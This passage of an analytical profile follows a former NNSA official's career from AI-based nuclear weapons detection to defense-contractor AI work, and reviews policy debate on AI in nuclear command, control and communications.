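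Reliability remains a concern, though much of the evidence is from 2025 and models have improved considerably since. The IAEA summary says that hallucinations, or plausible but false answers, were inevitable with the language models of the time. It adds that smaller models built for one task can be more reliable, and that AI cannot recommend conclusions about whether a state is complying. Argonne National Laboratory's *Optimizing Geospatial Assessments for Nuclear Safeguards Applications with Large Language Models* found that language models could help locate sites mentioned in public texts faster, but that people had to check the results against reliable maps and other data.

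*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested leading language models on 151 nuclear policy scenarios. In the escalation scenarios, how often the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons depended on which state they were advising and, for some models, on how the question was framed. This result does not bear directly on detection, but it supports Sheffield's view that a system needs to be tested on the particular decision it will inform.

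Better models will produce fewer false alarms, but they do not remove the problem of rare cases. Engineers can estimate a detector's false alarm rate by running it on many sites known to be innocent. To estimate how many real programs it would catch, they need to test it on real programs, and there have been only a few.

### NNSA's turn to commercial technology

NNSA has moved toward commercial suppliers. In June 2026, it announced a cloud computing system for secret nuclear weapons data, set up with Amazon Web Services (NNSA, 2026). According to GovCIO Media's *NNSA Chief Warns AI Race Demands Government Move Faster*, the agency's administrator, Brandon Williams, said that government spending on AI was "a rounding error" compared with the industry's and that the government could no longer set the pace. He warned that an agency that built its own isolated systems would end up in "the backwaters".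 His view of who leads AI is nearly the opposite of Sheffield's hope in 2021 that nuclear detection would help lead the whole field.

Williams, speaking at an Amazon event, based his argument on money and speed and did not address rare cases or false alarms. A laboratory can run its own specialized models on a commercial cloud, so the agreement with Amazon is compatible with most of Sheffield's recommendations. Neither announcement shows that the nonproliferation research office uses commercial models to look for weapons programs.

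Opinion within the laboratories is mixed. Baweja, Jain and Evans (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence for (AI) Nuclear Security*, asked 15 experts how another NNSA office, which helps protect nuclear facilities and material abroad, should approach AI. Many favored adapting commercial products, and only one wanted the office to develop its own. Some were wary of language models, and one saw "no clear use case" for them. The preference for commercial products partly reflected the office's limited resources. Protecting known facilities is also easier than detecting hidden ones.

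Sheffield was therefore right that agencies should not trust an off-the-shelf model to detect weapons programs without expert knowledge and testing on the task. Her case for turning to the national laboratories instead of companies is weaker now. The laboratories still have the weapons expertise and access to nuclear sites, but they increasingly combine these with models first developed by companies.

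### Risk and competition

Most of the risks Sheffield described were those of AI that does not work well enough. She used "bias" mainly to mean data that give a distorted picture of the world. Her office worked on explainability because of concerns about opacity. She also warned that typical national security data push standard models beyond their intended uses. Her office aimed for models that were "robust, ethical and secure", though the article says little about what would make them ethical.

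In the same article, she still wrote that the United States must adopt AI "to win in competition and conflict with China, Russia and emerging threats". She thought agencies could not wait for good data because the data would never be good enough. She believed the way to reduce the risks was to use better methods, which the laboratories could provide.

The two demands are harder to combine than she suggested. An agency in a hurry still has to test its systems, and Anderson and colleagues explain that this is difficult when there are few real cases. If developers repeatedly check their model against the same small test set, they gradually fit the model to that set, and its score rises even though it performs no better in real use. Anderson and colleagues also recommend that agencies keep monitoring a system after they start using it, since the data it receives may drift away from its training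 data.

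## War college, State Department advice and defense contractors

NNSA probably sent Sheffield to the Eisenhower School of the National Defense University in the second half of 2021. She went on detail, a temporary assignment in which federal employees keep their original positions. About two years later she was working in the defense industry, where her focus shifted from other countries' weapons programs to command and control, which is how commanders gather information, make decisions and send orders.

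### The Eisenhower School

The Eisenhower School, in Washington, DC, is one of the US war colleges, which prepare senior officers and civilian officials for top posts. It specializes in whether the country's industry and budget can supply what a strategy requires. Students work in groups, with each group studying one industry. According to the school's *Industry Studies Group Papers*, they also assess international industry, and their recommendations must account for available resources.

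In June 2022 the Lifeboat Foundation described Sheffield as a Space Industry fellow who would graduate that month with a master's degree in national security and resource strategy. Later biographies list the degree as completed.

The Eisenhower School (2022) published a summary of that year's space study in May. The group wrote that China and Russia understood how much the American economy and armed forces rely on satellites, and had developed ways to stop the United States from using them in a war. Meanwhile, many new companies were opening up access to space. The group wanted the government to strengthen its strategy in response to both. Sheffield probably worked on the study, but it was a group paper, so it is unclear which ideas were hers.

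The study was more favorable to commercial technology than her 2021 article on AI. The two positions are compatible, because a rocket built for commercial satellites can launch military satellites with few changes, while a model trained on everyday photographs has not learned to recognize reprocessing plants.

The Lifeboat Foundation also posted a video interview with her on June 3, 2022. The accompanying notes describe her career and NNSA's mission but don't include any of her answers.

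### The International Security Advisory Board

The Secretary of State's International Security Advisory Board is a panel of outside experts, many of them former officials, who give the State Department independent advice on subjects such as arms control and nonproliferation. In September 2023, NucleCast announced that Sheffield had recently become the board's "first-ever subject matter expert", a phrase the Potomac Officers Club also uses. The phrase suggests that she supplied technical knowledge to the members and was not a member herself, though neither biography explains the role. Advisory boards often hear from specialists, so "first-ever" probably refers to a formal title. No independent source has confirmed the claim.

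In October 2023 the board issued a report on AI, arms control and nonproliferation. It urged using methods from the national laboratories to detect nuclear weapons programs early, which is close to what Sheffield had argued at NNSA. None of her biographies mentions a role in the report, and if her appointment was as recent as NucleCast implied, much of the work may have been finished when she arrived. The similarity is weak evidence of her influence, because NNSA and the laboratories had promoted the same approach for years.

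It is also unclear whether she still advises the board. The Potomac Officers Club describes the role in the present tense, but its biography is undated. *Caroline Zier*, a page from the Leadership Council for Women in National Security, lists a former board member's service as 2022 to 2025, so the board's membership has changed since Sheffield's appointment.

### Raft

Sheffield's biographies list Raft directly after NNSA, and she was its senior director of data and AI by September 2023. Raft, based in Reston, Virginia, provides data platforms, software and AI tools to the Pentagon and intelligence agencies, according to GovCon Wire's *Air Force Veteran Trey Coleman Named Chief Product Officer at Raft* (2024).

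The Potomac Officers Club writes that Sheffield led the "growth and delivery" of Raft's data mesh and AI products for command, intelligence and surveillance. Among contractors, "growth" usually means winning new business, so she was probably responsible for sales as well as the products.

In a data mesh, each organization keeps control of its own data but publishes it in a form that others can find and use. Suppose a headquarters relies on ten systems that were never designed to work together. If engineers connect every pair directly, they must build and maintain 45 links (10 × 9 ÷ 2). If each system publishes its data in a common format, ten connections are enough, and adding an eleventh system takes one more instead of ten.

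In October 2024, Pacific Air Forces hired Raft to help modernize its air operations center in Hawaii. GovCon Wire's *Steve Morgan Appointed VP of Data at Raft* describes the planned product as a "sandbox" where developers can combine experimental models with live data. This lets a headquarters see how a model performs in real conditions before anyone depends on it. Sheffield had warned in 2021 that those conditions differ from the ones in training data, but nothing connects her with the contract, and she moved to her next employer in 2024.

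Raft's *Command and Control in the Age of AI* argues that command and control is the most ready for AI of the seven functions US doctrine identifies in military operations. The article doesn't credit Sheffield, and Raft had an obvious interest in the conclusion.

### SAIC

Sheffield joined SAIC, a much larger contractor, in 2024. As a systems integrator, SAIC makes products from different suppliers work together. She directed the portfolio that served the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which the Pentagon created in 2022 to speed up the use of data and AI across the armed forces. SAIC supplied the office with computing platforms, data services and AI. Shared services matter to such a customer because commands that each buy their own may end up with systems that cannot exchange data.

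Her fullest public account of this work is in *Practical Applications for AI in Military Operations*, a SAIC-sponsored article in Air & Space Forces Magazine. She said that the military would always have old systems and scattered data and should not wait for them to disappear. She said SAIC could connect them with "data layers" to give commanders a single picture of their resources. She recommended using AI first for routine tasks and business operations, to give people more time for harder problems.

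She also saw a place for AI in combat, giving the example of the Joint Fires Network, which sends US and allied forces in the Indo-Pacific data on threats. SAIC was involved in the pilot, and Sheffield expected more such projects, "where we're closing kill chains faster". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

The advice on routine tasks fits her 2021 argument, since errors in office work usually do little harm and general-purpose tools can handle much of it. Targeting fits less well because a mistake can kill people and the enemy hides and deceives, two of the conditions that had made her distrust standard AI. In the article she did say that users must be able to see how software works and whether it is "performing within the intended envelope", meaning the conditions for which its developers designed it. She did not explain how anyone would check this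 during a battle, though she was unlikely to dwell on such difficulties in a sponsored article.

A second sponsored item, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Harnessing the Power of AI on an Enterprise Scale*, is a video with Sheffield and a colleague. Its description refers to AI "evolving beyond bespoke applications". Sheffield had funded highly specialized systems at NNSA, so the phrase may reflect a change in her thinking or only a change in what her employer sold.

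Sheffield recalled in the first article that, as a federal program manager, she had often relied on contractors to tell her what other agencies had learned. The claim benefits SAIC, but it is plausible because one company may work for several agencies that seldom share what they learn with each other. That company also has a reason to recommend its own products.

In May 2025, NucleCast introduced her as SAIC's director of digital and AI programs, her most recent known job. GovCon Wire reported in January 2026 that Cameron Stanley had recently been appointed to head the office she served.

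### Nuclear command and control

The United States is modernizing its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system, which includes the sensors that would warn of an attack, the links through which the president would consult advisers, and the equipment that would carry orders to the forces. It also includes decision support, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* describes as combining data from many sources so that leaders can quickly understand a complex situation. Early-warning systems already use some automation to detect and track possible missile launches. Agahi writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026) that AI could improve how these systems process and verify information.

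Sheffield talked about AI in nuclear command, control and communications on NucleCast in September 2023 and May 2025. The notes to the first episode contain only her biography. According to NucleCast's summary of the second, she emphasized that people need to understand the specific applications of AI, that the nuclear community needs to collaborate, and that AI could improve decision-making. She and the host also discussed skepticism toward AI in the nuclear sector and the need for education to inform the debate. The summary does not specify which applications she favored or what limits she would set.

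Her point about specific applications is sound, because "AI in nuclear command" can refer to very different things. The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* reports that Air Force and Space Force officials were interested in using AI for faster decisions and secure delivery of orders, but also for maintenance and logistics. A program that wrongly predicts when a truck needs repair does little harm. The officials insisted that a human would always be "in the loop" to approve each action, or at least "on the loop" to supervise and intervene if needed. Sheffield had made a related point in her 2021 slides, telling researchers that being specific helps a tool win trust and adoption.

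The Federation of American Scientists (2025), a policy research group, was more cautious about using AI to improve decisions. After a meeting on the subject, it concluded that interest in AI for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) was growing faster than understanding of the risks. It added that nobody had properly tested key assumptions, including that AI would reduce decision time and make the nuclear balance more stable.

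The assumption about time shows why testing matters. A missile from Russia would take roughly 30 minutes to reach the United States. Suppose officers need eight minutes to confirm a launch and AI cuts this to three. If nothing else changes, the president gains five minutes to think. But if planners then expect an answer five minutes sooner, the president gains no time and must rely on information that people have had less time to check.

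Human control also depends on how people treat the machine's advice. In *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, the Federation of American Scientists lists automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer too readily, among the hazards. If a warning program is wrong in one report out of 1,000, an officer who checks each report independently and catches nine errors in ten reduces the error rate to one in 10,000. An officer who stops checking after seeing hundreds of correct reports leaves it at one in 1,000, although a human is still formally in the loop. In November 1979, US warning displays showed a large Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live system. Officers recognized the mistake when they checked the sensors directly and found no missiles.

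Sheffield's 2021 reasoning about rare events is another reason for caution. Sensors have recorded many missile tests and space launches, so developers have data for a program that detects a launch. But a program that assesses whether several launches amount to a nuclear missile attack would have to learn from simulations and expert knowledge, because no such attack has ever been recorded.

The same Federation paper warns that AI could weaken a country's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after an attack. If a country has 50 mobile launchers and an enemy can find 10 percent of them, about 45 would survive a first strike. If better sensors and AI raise the share to 90 percent, only about five would. The country's leaders would then have a stronger reason to fire early in a crisis, so an AI system that works as intended can still make war more likely.

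The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* calls for a review that extends beyond nuclear systems to conventional weapons, intelligence systems and computer networks, whose output can influence nuclear decisions. Judging applications one at a time could miss that influence. The paper's examples include the image analysis in Project Maven, a Pentagon AI program, and language models that help staff analyze missions. Data layers like SAIC's would belong in such a review, since they can pass one system's error to many others. The collaboration Sheffield calls for could help if it brought together the people responsible for conventional and nuclear systems.

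Her complaint about skepticism has some support. Lin (2025) finds that opinion on AI in nuclear weapons systems is mostly negative and that the fears of escalation behind it have some basis, but thinks these fears cover only a small part of what analysts should discuss. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisit their 2024 argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks.

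The Federation objected that tests and policy were missing. Education can answer skeptics who misunderstand the technology, but it can't fill those gaps. The Federation's claim that no government guidance existed to manage or constrain AI in NC3 was too sweeping, since the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear use. But that promise does not settle how accurate a decision-support tool has to be or who should test it. The Federation judged that NC3 was not ready for rapid adoption of AI, which gave the government a short time to set such rules before pressure to deploy AI increased.
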